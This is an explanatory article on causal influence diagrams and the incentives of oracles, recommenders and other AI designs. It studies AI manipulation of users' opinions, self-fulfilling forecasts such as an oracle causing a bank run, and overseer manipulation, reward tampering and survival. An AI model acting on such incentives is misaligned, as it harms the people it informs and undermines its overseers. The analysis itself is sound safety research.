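# Oracles, tools and agents in causal influence diagrams: do they have different incentives?

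## What are oracles, genies, sovereigns and tools, and what is a causal influence diagram?

A causal influence diagram is a graph of a decision. It shows what an AI system chooses, what it can observe before choosing, what its score depends on, and which things in the world cause which others. Since 2019, researchers, mostly at DeepMind and the University of Oxford, have used these diagrams to work out which parts of its surroundings, possibly including its users, a system would gain by influencing.

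Oracles, genies, sovereigns and tools are four designs for a very capable AI system. The philosopher Nick Bostrom compared them in chapter 10 of his book *Superintelligence* (2014), where he called them "castes". He was writing about machines far beyond human ability, but simpler systems of each kind are already in daily use.

### Bostrom's four designs

An oracle only answers questions. Bostrom's everyday example is the pocket calculator, which is an oracle only for arithmetic. A search engine is a partial oracle for general knowledge.

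A genie carries out one command and then waits for the next. In the discussion under *Superintelligence 15*, an online reading-group guide to the chapter, one commenter suggested industrial robots and GPS driving assistants as present-day genies. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, adds that each order should be limited enough to be completed with a bounded amount of effort and resources. The entry also lists as an advantage that such a system can ask its user questions before and during the task.

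A sovereign acts in the world on an open-ended mandate, possibly over a very long time. Despite the name, it need not be very powerful. The same commenter classifies an automated trading system as a small sovereign, and *Superintelligence 15* includes an AI that holds down an office job without taking over the world.

A tool is software meant to have no goals of its own. The standard example, Google Maps, comes from a 2012 argument by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, which *Superintelligence 16 tool AIs* quotes at length. Google Maps scores possible routes and displays the best one. A user who dislikes the route can change a setting and get another, and the program has no incentive to trick anyone. According to Karnofsky, tools and agents both start by calculating which action would maximise some quantity given the available data. An agent then takes that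 action, whereas a tool shows the calculation to a person. Bostrom doubted that a very powerful search for plans would stay so passive.

Bostrom stressed that oracles, genies and sovereigns overlap. A genie that receives only questions is in practice an oracle. An oracle that is asked how to get a job done can return step-by-step instructions or even the source code of a genie. A sovereign could have the goal of doing whatever its makers would have commanded a genie to do. Bostrom concluded that all three could ultimately achieve the same things, but that they suit different safety precautions. Operators can confine an oracle to a sealed machine with one output channel, but they can only partly confine a genie in this way and cannot confine a sovereign at all.

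*Superintelligence 15* instead tries to sort the designs on two scales, one for how far a system acts on a set of preferences and one for how much say people keep in what it does. The designs don't fit these scales neatly. Tools appear in two places because some software runs unattended without pursuing a goal, and an oracle can be either a kind of tool or a tightly constrained genie. Calling a system an "oracle" therefore doesn't establish whether any part of it pursues a goal.

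### Why an oracle looked safer

Before the book appeared, Bostrom had examined oracles with Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg in *Thinking inside the box* (2012). They chose oracles because the general problem of a superintelligent system with flawed goals and great power over the future had proved harder than people expected, and a system that only answers questions seemed a smaller problem. They still found considerable difficulties in controlling one. In *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, Armstrong wrote that superintelligent genies and sovereigns are obviously dangerous and that oracles appear more benign, then asked whether oracles really are.

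*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) gives two arguments for oracles. An oracle affects the world only through its answers, and its designers can build it without long-term goals. Bostrom proposed keeping an oracle's goals short-term by loading a single question into memory, having the program stop as soon as it had answered, and resetting the machine for the next question. He worried that an oracle whose goal was accuracy over all the questions it would ever receive would gain by manipulating its users into asking easier ones.

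An older objection is that even an oracle needs goals. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, argued in a passage reproduced in *Superintelligence 15* that an AI needs goals to decide how to think, because it has to plan what knowledge to acquire and pick one answer from an enormous space of possible responses. He thought people overlook this because they don't notice themselves wanting anything when they glance at a watch to tell someone the time.

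The objection is right that something inside a capable oracle must select answers by some criterion. But that doesn't tell us what the criterion favours, or whether a change in the outside world could satisfy it. A chess program, for example, selects its moves by a demanding criterion that no change in the weather would help satisfy.

Restricting a system to text output limits how it can affect the world, but doesn't determine whether its score would rise if the world changed. Suppose a trusted oracle, scored on accuracy, predicts that a company will fail within a week. If investors read the prediction and pull out, the company may fail because of it, and the oracle would then get full marks even though it only produced text. To tell whether the four designs differ in what a system gains by influencing the world, or only in how it can act, we need to represent what the system is scored on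 separately from what it can do. A causal influence diagram shows both in one picture.

### Reading a diagram arrow by arrow

A diagram has three kinds of node. A decision node stands for something the system chooses. A utility node stands for something the system tries to maximize, such as a reward or a score, and always takes real-number values. The remaining nodes are chance nodes, which stand for facts about the world that neither the system nor its score fixes directly. Everitt and colleagues draw decisions as rectangles, utilities as octagons and chance nodes as circles. Other papers use squares for decisions and diamonds for utilities, with no difference in meaning.

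The running example is a program that recommends how many calories a person should eat, with the person's fitness as its objective. The right intake depends on how active the person is, which the program cannot measure, so it relies on the step count from a fitness tracker. The diagram has four arrows connecting four nodes: physical activity and step count (chance), calorie intake (decision) and fitness (utility).

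- Physical activity → step count. People who move more take more steps, so activity causes the tracker's reading.
- Step count → calorie intake. This arrow ends in a decision, which makes it an information link, and the authors draw it dotted. It means that the program knows the step count when it chooses.
- Calorie intake → fitness. The recommendation affects how fit the person becomes.
- Physical activity → fitness. Exercise affects fitness too, whatever the program recommends.

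The missing arrows matter just as much. There is no arrow from physical activity to calorie intake, so the program has to choose without seeing activity itself. Leaving out an arrow from calorie intake to physical activity means assuming that people do not walk more or less because of what they eat. If that assumption is false, the diagram is wrong, and any conclusions drawn from it may be wrong too. The arrows also cannot form a loop. The program cannot observe the resulting fitness before it makes its recommendation, because fitness depends partly on that recommendation.

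A policy is the rule by which the system chooses its decision from what it observes. Here it would be a rule from step counts to calorie recommendations, possibly with some randomness in it. Formally a policy π gives a probability to each decision for each combination of observed values. Its expected utility is the average total of the utility nodes when the system follows it:

V(π) = E[U₁ + U₂ + … | π]

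A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher V(π). Claims about incentives apply to systems that follow an optimal policy.

### Graphs, numbers and interventions

The four nodes and four arrows form a graph. It shows which variables can depend directly on which others, but not how strong the dependence is or whether it is positive or negative. A model, as Everitt and colleagues use the term, adds a finite list of possible values for every node and, for every node except the decision, the probability of each value given the values of its parents (the nodes with arrows into it). The policy supplies the probabilities for the decision.

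A made-up example shows what difference this makes. Suppose half the users are active and half are inactive, and the program can recommend a high or a low intake. An active person reaches a fitness of 10 on the high intake and 4 on the low one. An inactive person reaches 2 on the high intake and 6 on the low one. The tracker reports many steps or few, and its report matches the person's real activity 80% of the time. The table gives the expected fitness under each of the four policies without randomness, first with this tracker and then with a useless one that is right only half the time.

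| Policy | Tracker right 8 times in 10 | Tracker right 5 times in 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Always recommend high | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Always recommend low | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| High after many steps, low after few | 7.0 | 5.5 |
| Low after many steps, high after few | 4.0 | 5.5 |

With the good tracker, the optimal policy follows the step count, but with the useless one it ignores the count and recommends the high intake to everybody. Both columns belong to the same graph, so the graph alone can show that a step count might be worth using, but not that it is. Most results about incentives have this form. Researchers say that a diagram *admits* an incentive if at least one choice of numbers for that diagram produces it. This is a much weaker claim than saying that a particular system has the incentive. Negative results are stronger, because if a diagram does not admit an incentive, no choice of numbers can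 produce it.

Intervening on a variable means setting it from outside, overriding whatever normally causes it. This is different from observing the variable, as the tracker example shows. If the program observes many steps, the chance that the person is active goes up from 50% to 80%, and recommending a high intake gives an expected fitness of 8.4. If somebody intervenes by strapping the tracker to a dog, the reading is still "many steps", but the chance that the person is active stays at 50%, and the same recommendation gives an expected fitness of only 6. In the graph, an intervention on step count deletes the arrow from physical activity to step count and leaves everything else in place. The intervention can affect variables downstream of step count, but not its causes.

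An intervention can also be soft, meaning that it changes how a variable depends on its causes without fixing its value. For example, a firmware update could make the tracker right 95 times in 100, which, with the numbers above, would raise the best achievable fitness from 7 to 7.75. The recommender would gain from that update but can't cause it, because the only arrow out of its decision leads to fitness. Later work builds on this distinction between benefiting from a change and being able to cause it. A system has an instrumental control incentive on a variable only when its own decision can change its utility through that variable.

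*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) rebuilt the models so that they could also handle questions about single cases. It moved all the randomness into background variables, one for each node. A fixed function then determines each node other than the decision from its parents and its background variable, and choosing a policy supplies the function for the decision. In one example, a system picks posts for a user. The posts affect the user's opinions, and posts and opinions together affect how much the user clicks. With the background variables held fixed, one can ask what this same user's opinions would have been had the system shown apolitical posts instead of political ones. A table of probabilities does not in general answer that question, because it describes how users respond on average.

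### Where the method comes from

Influence diagrams existed for decades before they were applied to AI systems. In 1966, Ronald Howard defined the value of information as the amount by which a decision improves if one learns some fact first. In 1984, Howard and James Matheson set out influence diagrams to help people make hard decisions. A firm might use one to judge whether a market survey was worth its price. Not all arrows in those diagrams had to be causal. The strict causal reading comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, whose causal graphs also supply the notion of intervention used here.

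The DeepMind papers of 2019 combined the two traditions by requiring every arrow to reflect the causal structure of the environment. One of them, *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019), presented diagrams of many of the main proposals for building safe advanced AI, including question-answering systems, so that readers could compare their assumptions. The 2021 paper, by researchers from DeepMind, Oxford and Toronto, merged two earlier preprints and added fuller proofs. Everitt and colleagues describe their use of influence diagrams as an inversion of the traditional one. Howard and Matheson's diagrams were meant to help a decision-maker choose well, while the newer ones help someone else predict what a decision-maker, now a machine-learning system, will do.

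Prediction of this kind treats the system as if it pursued its utility. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this the intentional stance, which explains a thing's behaviour by attributing goals and beliefs to it. The physical stance would instead trace its mechanism. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* explicitly adopts the intentional stance and calls an agent's utility "a kind of fiction". For example, once a system has finished training, its parameters are frozen and it receives no more reward, so there may be no quantity in the machine that it is increasing. But it still behaves much as if it were maximising its training reward, and according to the paper that is enough to justify a utility node.

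They also list cases where the stance fits poorly. A system with limited reasoning power may not act as an ideal decision-maker would, and an attacker can craft an input that confuses it into behaviour that serves no goal. A goal-directed system may also stop being goal-directed because it modifies itself or breaks.

The difficulty is greater for tools. Karnofsky granted that one could fit a utility function to the behaviour of Google Maps, as one could to any set of actions, but he denied that any such function drives the program. A causal influence diagram can still apply if he is right, because it makes no claim about what happens inside the software. But the fitted utility must predict what the program will do in situations outside those used to fit it, and a utility function that one can tailor to any behaviour after the fact predicts nothing.

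## How does a diagram show that a system gains by controlling something?

The calorie recommender would gain from a better tracker but can't bring one about. A variable has value of control if the system would gain from controlling it, whether or not it can. An instrumental control incentive also requires that the system can affect the variable. A designer can test for both by following the arrows in the graph, before anybody knows the probabilities.

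### Value of control

A variable X has positive value of control if the system could do better by choosing how X depends on its causes as well as choosing its policy. In other words, the system gets to make a soft intervention on X. If g stands for the new rule for X and U for the total utility, the condition is

max over π of E[U | π] < max over π and g of E[U | π, g]

In 2019, Everitt and colleagues published a graphical test for whether a system gains by controlling something, and they called such a gain an "intervention incentive". Their 2021 paper returned to the older term from decision analysis, "value of control".

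With the good tracker, the calorie recommender could reach an expected fitness of at most 7. If it could also choose how the step count responds to activity, it would make the tracker perfect and reach 8. If it could choose how active people are, it would make everybody active, recommend the high intake and reach 10. Activity affects fitness through an arrow that bypasses the decision, so Everitt and colleagues call this an incentive for direct control. Controlling the step count helps only because it gives the recommender better information about activity, so they call that an incentive for information.

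Now suppose the program also sees an estimate of walking distance that software computes from the step count alone. The program gains nothing by controlling the estimate, because it already has the step count and can ignore anything derived from it. Yet the diagram has a path of arrows from the estimate through the recommendation to fitness. The test therefore begins by deleting useless information links. A link is useless if the observation gives the system no information about any utility its decision can affect beyond what it gets from its decision and all its other observations.

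The graph also shows this, through a rule called d-separation. Information passes along a chain of arrows, or between two effects of a common cause, unless the system already has the value of a node along the way. Between two causes of a common effect, it passes only if the system has the value of that effect or of something further downstream. The step count or the decision blocks every route from the distance estimate to fitness, so the link from the estimate is removed.

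Once the useless links are removed, a diagram admits positive value of control for a variable exactly when a directed path, one that follows the arrows forward, leads from that variable to a utility node. This is Theorem 14 of the 2019 paper and Theorem 16 of the 2021 paper. Correlation with the utility isn't enough. Everitt and colleagues give the example of dirty gym clothes, which are worth observing because they are a sign of exercise. But dirtying someone's clothes doesn't make them fitter, so the graph has no directed path from the clothes to fitness.

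The theorem is sound, meaning that without such a path, no choice of numbers gives the variable any value of control. This is because some optimal policy ignores the useless observations, and under that policy changing the variable never affects the utility. The theorem is also complete, meaning that wherever the path exists, at least one choice of numbers gives the variable value of control. The proof constructs a model in which controlling the variable either changes the utility or improves what the system knows when it decides. A more precise test would therefore need information beyond the graph.

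### Adding the ability to control

The main example in the 2021 paper is the system that picks posts for a user, now with clicks as its utility. The full diagram adds the user's original opinions, which shape the later ones along with the posts, and a model of those original opinions, which the algorithm sees. (The diagram treats a whole series of posts as one decision, which is not the only way to draw it.)

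Every node other than the decision has a directed path to clicks, so they can all have positive value of control. This includes the opinions the user held before the algorithm acted, which no post can change. Checking for positive value of control therefore does little to help a designer identify what the algorithm might manipulate.

In 2019 Everitt and colleagues wrote that if a flagged variable lies downstream of the decision, the system may use its decision to control that variable as a means to utility. If the variable isn't downstream, then according to the diagram the system can't affect it, just as people can't change the strength of gravity. Everitt and colleagues still thought the result was useful, because a diagram is only approximate and may lack an arrow that exists in reality. For instance, the right sequence of moves can make a Super Mario game run arbitrary code, and a system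 that found such a sequence could in principle rewrite its own reward.

The 2021 paper built the ability to control into its definition, which compares two cases. In the first, the system makes its optimal decision. In the second, it makes the same decision, and the decision's other effects stay in place, but X takes the value it would have had under some other decision, d. If the expected utility differs between the two cases, part of the decision's effect on utility travels through X.

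This puts one "what if" inside another, so it is called a nested counterfactual. Write X_d for the value X would take under decision d, U(X_d) for the utility when X is held at that value, and o for what the system observes. There is an instrumental control incentive on X if, for every optimal policy π,

E[U(X_d) | π, o] ≠ E[U | π, o]

By the graphical test in Theorem 18 of the 2021 paper, a diagram admits an instrumental control incentive on X exactly when a directed path runs from the decision through X to a utility node. The test doesn't require deleting useless information links first, because the graph has no loops, so a path that follows the arrows out of the decision can't return to it through one of those links.

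Soundness has a short proof. If no such path exists, then either the decision doesn't affect X, so X_d is the value X had anyway, or X doesn't affect the utility, so replacing its value with X_d makes no difference.

For completeness, take any path from the decision through X to a utility node. Let every node on it be 0 or 1, let each node after the decision copy the one before it, and fix everything else at 0. The utility then equals the decision, so the only optimal policy chooses 1 and earns 1. If the system had chosen 0, X would have been 0. Holding X at 0 makes every later node on the path 0, including the utility. Carey's doctoral thesis, *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (2024), extends the same construction to sets of variables.

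Several older worries about AI fit this definition. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has suggested that an advanced system would try to manipulate its objective or its human overseer to obtain reward. Everitt and colleagues interpret this as an instrumental control incentive on the objective or the overseer's behaviour. Carey's further examples are a system's survival, its access to computing power, and self-fulfilling predictions.

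### The recommender in numbers

An invented example illustrates the definition. The user starts out moderate, and the algorithm can show either a calm post, which leaves the user moderate, or a provocative one, which polarises the user.

| Post | User's opinion at the time of clicking | Click rate |
|---|---|---|
| Calm | Moderate | 0.5 |
| Provocative | Moderate | 0.4 |
| Provocative | Polarised | 0.8 |

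The calm post gets a click rate of 0.5 and the provocative post 0.8, so the optimal policy shows the provocative post. The nested counterfactual keeps that post but holds the user's opinion where the calm post would have left it. This is the middle row, which never actually happens because nobody sees the provocative post and stays moderate. Since the click rate falls from 0.8 to 0.4, there is an instrumental control incentive on the user's opinion.

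The provocative post beats the calm post by 0.3 because it changes the user's opinions. That change is worth 0.4, and without it the provocative post would lose by 0.1.

Value of control gives a different answer here. Calculating it requires the one missing rate, for a calm post shown to a polarised user, which we will assume is 0.3. The algorithm then already gets the highest rate that any combination of post and opinion can produce, 0.8. Setting the user's opinion directly would add nothing, so opinion has no value of control in this model, even though the algorithm's whole advantage comes through its influence on that opinion. Any variable that passes the graphical test for an instrumental control incentive also passes the graphical test for value of control, but a particular model can have the incentive without the value of control, as this example shows.

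### Changing the objective

Everitt and colleagues propose removing the incentive by changing what the algorithm is rewarded for. A separately trained model predicts how often the user would click, given the user's original opinions, and the algorithm maximises that prediction instead of real clicks. In the example, the prediction for a moderate user is 0.5 for the calm post and 0.4 for the provocative one, so the algorithm chooses the calm post.

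In the new diagram, no arrow leads from the user's later opinions to the utility, so the path from the posts through those opinions doesn't reach it. No choice of numbers can therefore produce an instrumental control incentive on those opinions. The path through predicted clicks remains, so the algorithm still gains by finding content that the user wants.

The effect on the user depends heavily on how the engineers train the predictor. Suppose they use ordinary click logs, and most of the people who saw provocative posts in those logs were already polarised by earlier ones. The predictor may then rate the provocative post at 0.8, and the algorithm will show it. The user ends up polarised, even though the algorithm still has no instrumental control incentive on this user's opinions, since changing them would not change the score. Everitt and colleagues therefore want the predictor to estimate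 what the original user would click, and suggest training it on posts that people see individually.

Carey instead draws the objective as the clicks the user would have given after seeing inert content that changes nobody's opinions. Nobody can observe these hypothetical clicks, because real users click with the opinions they actually have. Even experiments cannot recover them without further assumptions. Carey cites 2022 work by Carroll and colleagues, who found one set of assumptions that is enough. They infer a user's hidden opinions from gradual shifts in behaviour over long sequences of interaction.

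A path-specific objective leaves out the effects that travel along certain paths. It works only if the variable it protects can withstand unintended influence, and Carey considers it an open question when variables can do this.

### What a path leaves open

All four cases in the next table have the same graph and differ only in the rate for a provocative post shown to a moderate user. In each, the calm post earns 0.5 from a moderate user and the provocative post polarises whoever sees it, so the algorithm always shows the provocative post and earns 0.8.

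| Case | Provocative post, moderate user | Provocative post, polarised user | Instrumental control incentive on opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 0.8 | Yes: polarisation adds 0.4 |
| B | 0.79 | 0.8 | Yes: polarisation adds 0.01 |
| C | 0.8 | 0.8 | No |
| D | 0.9 | 0.8 | Yes: polarisation costs 0.1 |

In case C the graph admits the incentive, but this algorithm doesn't have it. Carey notes that nobody has yet established how often a system has the incentives its diagram admits. He thinks it might be possible to prove that it usually does, because a similar result exists for d-separation. Variables that the d-separation rule leaves connected are dependent for almost every choice of numbers. Such a proof wouldn't show whether the typical incentive is more like case A or case B.

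Cases A and B differ only in the strength of the incentive, which the graph doesn't show. If a designer finds a path from the decision through a user's opinions to the score, they know there may be a problem, but they can't tell from the path whether it is serious enough to need a redesign or too small to notice.

In case D, the algorithm loses clicks by polarising the user. It would earn 0.9 if the provocative post left opinions alone, but it shows the post anyway because the calm one earns only 0.5. The definition still counts this as an incentive, which may be surprising. It requires only that the two expected utilities differ, not that the actual one is higher, so an incentive to influence opinion does not imply that the algorithm gains by doing so.

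*The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) separates instrumental control incentives from intention, which concerns why an agent chose its policy. Carey describes two ways to test for intention. One, which he calls subtractive intent, removes the chosen policy's effect on a variable and checks whether the policy then does no better than the alternative. Only case A passes, because without the polarisation the provocative post would earn 0.4, below the calm post's 0.5, whereas in B, C and D the provocative post would still win.

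Additive intent, which Carey says is equivalent to the definition in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, reverses this. It gives the alternative policy the same effect, without that policy having to cause it, and checks whether the alternative then does as well as the chosen policy. If a calm post earns 0.3 from a polarised user, as assumed above, it still does worse in all four cases, so the test finds no intent to influence opinion even in case A. The test would find that intent in case A if the rate were 0.8 or more.

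These tests also use the agent's beliefs about the world, which may be mistaken. But subtractive intent, additive intent and instrumental control incentives share a graphical criterion, a directed path from the decision through the variable to a utility node. If there is no such path, all three can be ruled out, but the graph alone can't be used to distinguish between them.

### Side effects

In case C, the algorithm has no incentive to polarise the user, because the click rate is the same whether or not the user is polarised. It polarises the user only as a side effect of showing the post that gets the most clicks. The definition of an instrumental control incentive deliberately excludes such side effects, however large or predictable they are.

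Carey adds a concept that includes them, called the impact incentive. The designer picks a baseline policy, such as always showing calm posts, along with a distance measure and a threshold. A variable has an impact incentive on it if every optimal policy moves it further than the threshold from its value under the baseline. With calm posts as the baseline and a low enough threshold, all four cases in the table have an impact incentive.

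The graphical test is also looser. A diagram admits an impact incentive on a variable if both the variable and some utility node are downstream of the decision, even without a path between them. The recommender that maximises predicted clicks meets this condition because its posts still affect the user's opinions. The redesign rules out an instrumental control incentive on those opinions but not an impact incentive.

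*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) similarly defines an incentive to influence for systems whose actions can change the reward function itself. Its definition is broader than the 2021 definitions, which would count some of this influence as an "accidental side-effect" rather than an incentive. The paper describes its broader definition as more conservative.

One remedy for side effects is to penalize the system for moving a sensitive variable away from the baseline. Carey points out that the penalty adds a path from the decision through the sensitive variable to the utility, so the system acquires an instrumental control incentive on the very variable the designer wanted to protect. The designer may want this. If other people's posts are pushing users toward political extremism, the penalty gives a recommender an incentive to counteract the posts' influence,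 which a path-specific objective would not. Whether an instrumental control incentive is harmful therefore depends on which value of the variable raises the system's utility.

### Several decisions

The theorems so far cover diagrams with one decision. When a diagram has several decisions, an incentive at one can depend on what the system does at the others. Carey's example is a combination lock that opens on 9, 9. If the system enters 9 at the first decision, the second digit determines whether the lock opens, so the second decision has an instrumental control incentive on that digit. If the system enters 8 first, the second digit makes no difference and the incentive disappears.

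Carey therefore distinguishes four versions of each incentive. The incentive may have to hold under every policy or only under some policy, and the policies considered may be all possible ones or only the optimal ones. The weakest version requires just one policy, optimal or not, that produces the incentive. One can rule it out by replacing every other decision with a chance node and applying the single-decision test. If the test finds no path, none of the four versions can occur. Negative results therefore also hold for systems that make many decisions, while a positive result means only that some behaviour at the other decisions would create the incentive.

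*MONA* (2025) uses Theorem 18 in this setting to compare two ways of training a system that takes a sequence of actions. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits each action with all the rewards that follow it. Paths therefore run from an action through every later state to some later reward, so the diagram admits an instrumental control incentive on all of those states. The alternative, "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", credits an action only with its immediate reward and an approval score for that step. The paths from the action then end at the immediate state, the immediate reward and the approval score, and none passes through a later state to a utility.

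The theorem in *MONA* states both results in terms of the incentives an agent "has". For the incentives that are present, the proof shows only that the diagram admits them, because it relies on a criterion for what a diagram admits. "Has" is justified for the later states, because they have no path to a utility, so a myopically trained system has no instrumental control incentive on them, whatever the probabilities and utilities are.

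## When does an oracle gain by influencing the world or its judge?

An oracle that answers one question makes a single decision, so the path test for instrumental control incentives applies to it directly. The path can run through the events the answer is about or through the person who judges whether the answer was correct.

### The oracle's diagram

Everitt and colleagues drew a diagram of a question-answering system in 2019. It has two chance nodes (the query and the world state), a decision node (the answer) and a utility node (the reward). The world state represents the facts the question is about, such as whether a company will still be in business in a week.

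- Query → answer. The oracle knows the question when it answers.
- Query → reward, answer → reward and world state → reward. Whether an answer is correct depends on what someone asked, what the oracle answered and what turned out to be the case.
- Answer → world state. People read the answer and act on it.

The diagram admits an instrumental control incentive on the world state only because the last arrow completes a path from the answer through the world state to the reward.

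Value of control requires only an arrow from the world state to the reward, which must be there for correct answers to earn more than wrong ones. An oracle whose answers nobody reads would still gain if it could make the world match its answer, but it has no way to do so. Everitt and colleagues give the example of the counterfactual oracle, which earns reward only when nobody reads its answer.

Bostrom's precaution of resetting the machine after each question does not remove the path, because the forecast, its effect on the company and the reward all occur within the same question.

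In ordinary supervised learning the path is missing. The system learns to match labels, which are the correct answers supplied with its training examples. A photograph's label stays the same whatever the system guesses, so no arrow leads from the answer to the label. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* gives theorem proving as another case with this structure, since a program can check a proposed proof automatically. After training, such a system keeps answering as though its answers had no effect on the label, even if people now read them and react.

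The labels are not always independent of the predictions. If a stock-price predictor learns online, traders may act on a prediction and change the price that later serves as its label. Two predictors with the same software and questions can therefore differ in this incentive, depending on whether their predictions can affect their labels.

### A company that fails because of a forecast

Suppose an oracle is asked whether a company will fail within a week, and it scores 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If nobody reads the forecast, the company fails with probability 0.3. If people read "fail", investors pull out and the probability of failure rises to 0.9. If they read "survive", that probability drops to 0.2.

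| Answer | Chance of failure after people read it | Expected reward | Expected reward if the company fared as it would have after the other answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Fail" | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| "Survive" | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.1 |

The optimal oracle answers "fail", predicting a failure that its own answer makes likely. The last column applies the definition of an instrumental control incentive: the oracle still answers "fail", but the company's outcome is what it would have been had the oracle answered "survive". The expected reward then falls from 0.9 to 0.2, so "fail" is a good answer only because of its effect on the company.

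If an oracle were trained on labels from companies that nobody had made forecasts about, three in ten of those companies would have failed, so it would answer "survive". In use, that answer would be right 80% of the time. The oracle that answers "fail" is right 90% of the time, but its answer makes the company four and a half times as likely to fail as the answer "survive" does. Neither answer is deceptive, since each names the more likely outcome once people have read it. Anyone who compared the two oracles on accuracy alone would choose the one whose answer makes companies more likely to fail.

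In general, let a be the chance of failure after people read "fail", and b the chance after they read "survive". "Fail" earns a and "survive" earns 1 − b, so the oracle announces failure whenever a + b is greater than 1. If the panic had raised the chance of failure only to 0.75, the sum would be 0.95 and the oracle would answer "survive". It would still have an instrumental control incentive on the company's fate, because "survive" would earn 0.25 instead of 0.8 if the company's fate were fixed at what it would have been after "fail". Most people would welcome that influence, since a reassuring forecast helps the company stay in business. Ties aside, the incentive exists whenever a and b differ.

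Acting on an answer can make it wrong, or make it look wrong. Everitt and colleagues mention a trader who asks for next week's price of a stock and may make the answer wrong just by trading on it. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) gives the example of an epidemic forecast that leads to drastic public-health measures and then looks mistaken.

Suppose a warning about the company brings a rescue and cuts its chance of failure to 0.2, while a forecast of survival makes its managers careless and raises that chance to 0.9. "Fail" then scores 0.2 and "survive" only 0.1. An oracle scored on accuracy can gain here by being less useful. If it could phrase "survive" so obscurely that nobody reacted, and still get credit for it, it would score 0.7.

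### Stable forecasts and optimal forecasts

These calculations assume an oracle that takes its own influence into account, but not every training method produces one. Machine-learning researchers study this question as part of performative prediction, which is prediction that influences the outcome it predicts. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that judges a loan applicant to be risky and charges them a higher interest rate, which makes them more likely to default.

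Write θ for a model's parameters, D(θ) for the distribution of cases and outcomes that arises once people act on the model's predictions, and ℓ(Z; θ) for the model's loss on a case Z. Perdomo and colleagues define two standards that a model can meet:

optimal: θ_PO minimises E[ℓ(Z; θ)] over θ, with Z drawn from D(θ)

stable: θ_PS minimises E[ℓ(Z; θ)] over θ, with Z drawn from D(θ_PS)

In the definition of an optimal model, changing θ also changes the data, so a model can score better by making the world easier to predict. The definition of a stable model holds the data fixed at what the deployed model produced, even as θ changes. A stable model is therefore the best fit to the data it helped produce, and retraining it on fresh data gives the same model.

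In the company example both answers are stable, but only "fail" is optimal. If the oracle has been answering "survive", one company in five fails, and retraining on those outcomes gives "survive" again. If it has been answering "fail", nine companies in ten fail, and retraining gives "fail" again. A developer who starts from records made before there were any forecasts gets "survive" and keeps getting it, because the data never include outcomes that followed the other answer. A developer who starts from records made during a panic could get stuck on "fail", a self-fulfilling prediction, even though retraining doesn't search for such predictions.

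Perdomo and colleagues show that an optimal forecast can overstate a coin's bias. The coin has a visible mark X, either 1 or −1. The model forecasts heads with probability ½ + θX, and the actual probability is ½ + μX + εθX, so ε measures the forecast's influence. Under squared-error loss, the stable model has θ = μ/(1 − ε) and the optimal one has θ = μ/(1 − 2ε).

When μ = ε = 0.2 and the coin is marked 1, a forecast of 50% leads to heads 70% of the time. A model retrained on those results forecasts 70%, which raises the frequency to 74%, and further rounds settle at 75%, where forecast and frequency agree. The forecast with the lowest average squared error is about 83%, which leads to heads only about 77% of the time. This forecast is more than six points too high, but it makes the coin more predictable, and its error is slightly lower than at 75% (0.183 against 0.188).

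Retraining doesn't always settle. Perdomo and colleagues prove that it converges to a single stable model if ε < γ/β, where ε limits how far the data can shift when the parameters change slightly, and γ and β describe the loss's curvature and smoothness. The company example has two stable answers, so it can't meet these conditions. In another of their examples, the outcome is always the opposite of what the forecast suggests, and retraining alternates between 0 and 1 forever. They also show that stable and optimal models are close together when the influence is weak and the loss is well behaved, so a forecaster that few people react to has little to gain by exploiting its influence.

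Later work extends these results. The survey *Performative Prediction* (2023) describes a setting in which a forecaster loses its readers' trust when its predictions are inaccurate, which changes how much influence it has. It also covers generative models trained partly on their own output, where retraining converges if the share of generated data is small enough. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) reports similar stability results for language models.

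This distinction determines when we draw the arrow from answer to world state. In each round of retraining, the labels exist before the new model gives any answer, so we leave the arrow out of that round's diagram, even if earlier answers helped to produce those labels. We include the arrow when training rewards the system for what happens after its own answer. Methods for finding the optimal model often work this way. A bandit algorithm, for instance, tries different predictions and compares the results. Given enough similar companies, it would learn that "fail" scores higher.

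### Why honest probabilities don't maximise the score

An oracle could report a probability instead of a yes or no. Strictly proper scoring rules are a long-standing way to reward honest probabilities, because a forecaster gets the highest expected score only by reporting what it believes. This guarantee assumes that the report doesn't affect the outcome. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) examines the case where it does. The paper calls a report honest, or a fixed point, if it equals the forecaster's belief about the outcome given that it makes that report.

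Their example is a newspaper's AI that predicts whether there will be a run on a bank. If the paper prints a probability p, the actual probability of a run is

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

The three honest reports are 10%, 60% and 90%. Under the quadratic scoring rule, the score is twice the probability given to the actual outcome, minus the sum of the squares of all the reported probabilities. Reports of 10% and 90% both have an expected score of 0.82, while 60% gets only 0.52 because the outcome is less certain. The highest expected score is 0.892, for a report of 100%, which leads to a bank run with probability 94.6%. An oracle that maximizes its expected score would therefore probably cause a bank run and overstate its probability.

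Generally, a small change from an honest report barely lowers the expected score by itself, because under a proper scoring rule the expected score peaks at the honest report. But the change also shifts the probability of the outcome, and the score rises if that shift makes the outcome easier to predict. Honesty is therefore optimal only if no small change in the report would make the outcome easier to predict.

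Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for every strictly proper scoring rule, there are situations in which only one report is honest and a different report scores higher. This can happen even when the world dampens the forecast's influence. They also show that, under fairly mild assumptions about how outcomes respond to reports, the optimal report is almost never honest, excluding reports that give some outcome a probability of 0 or 1.

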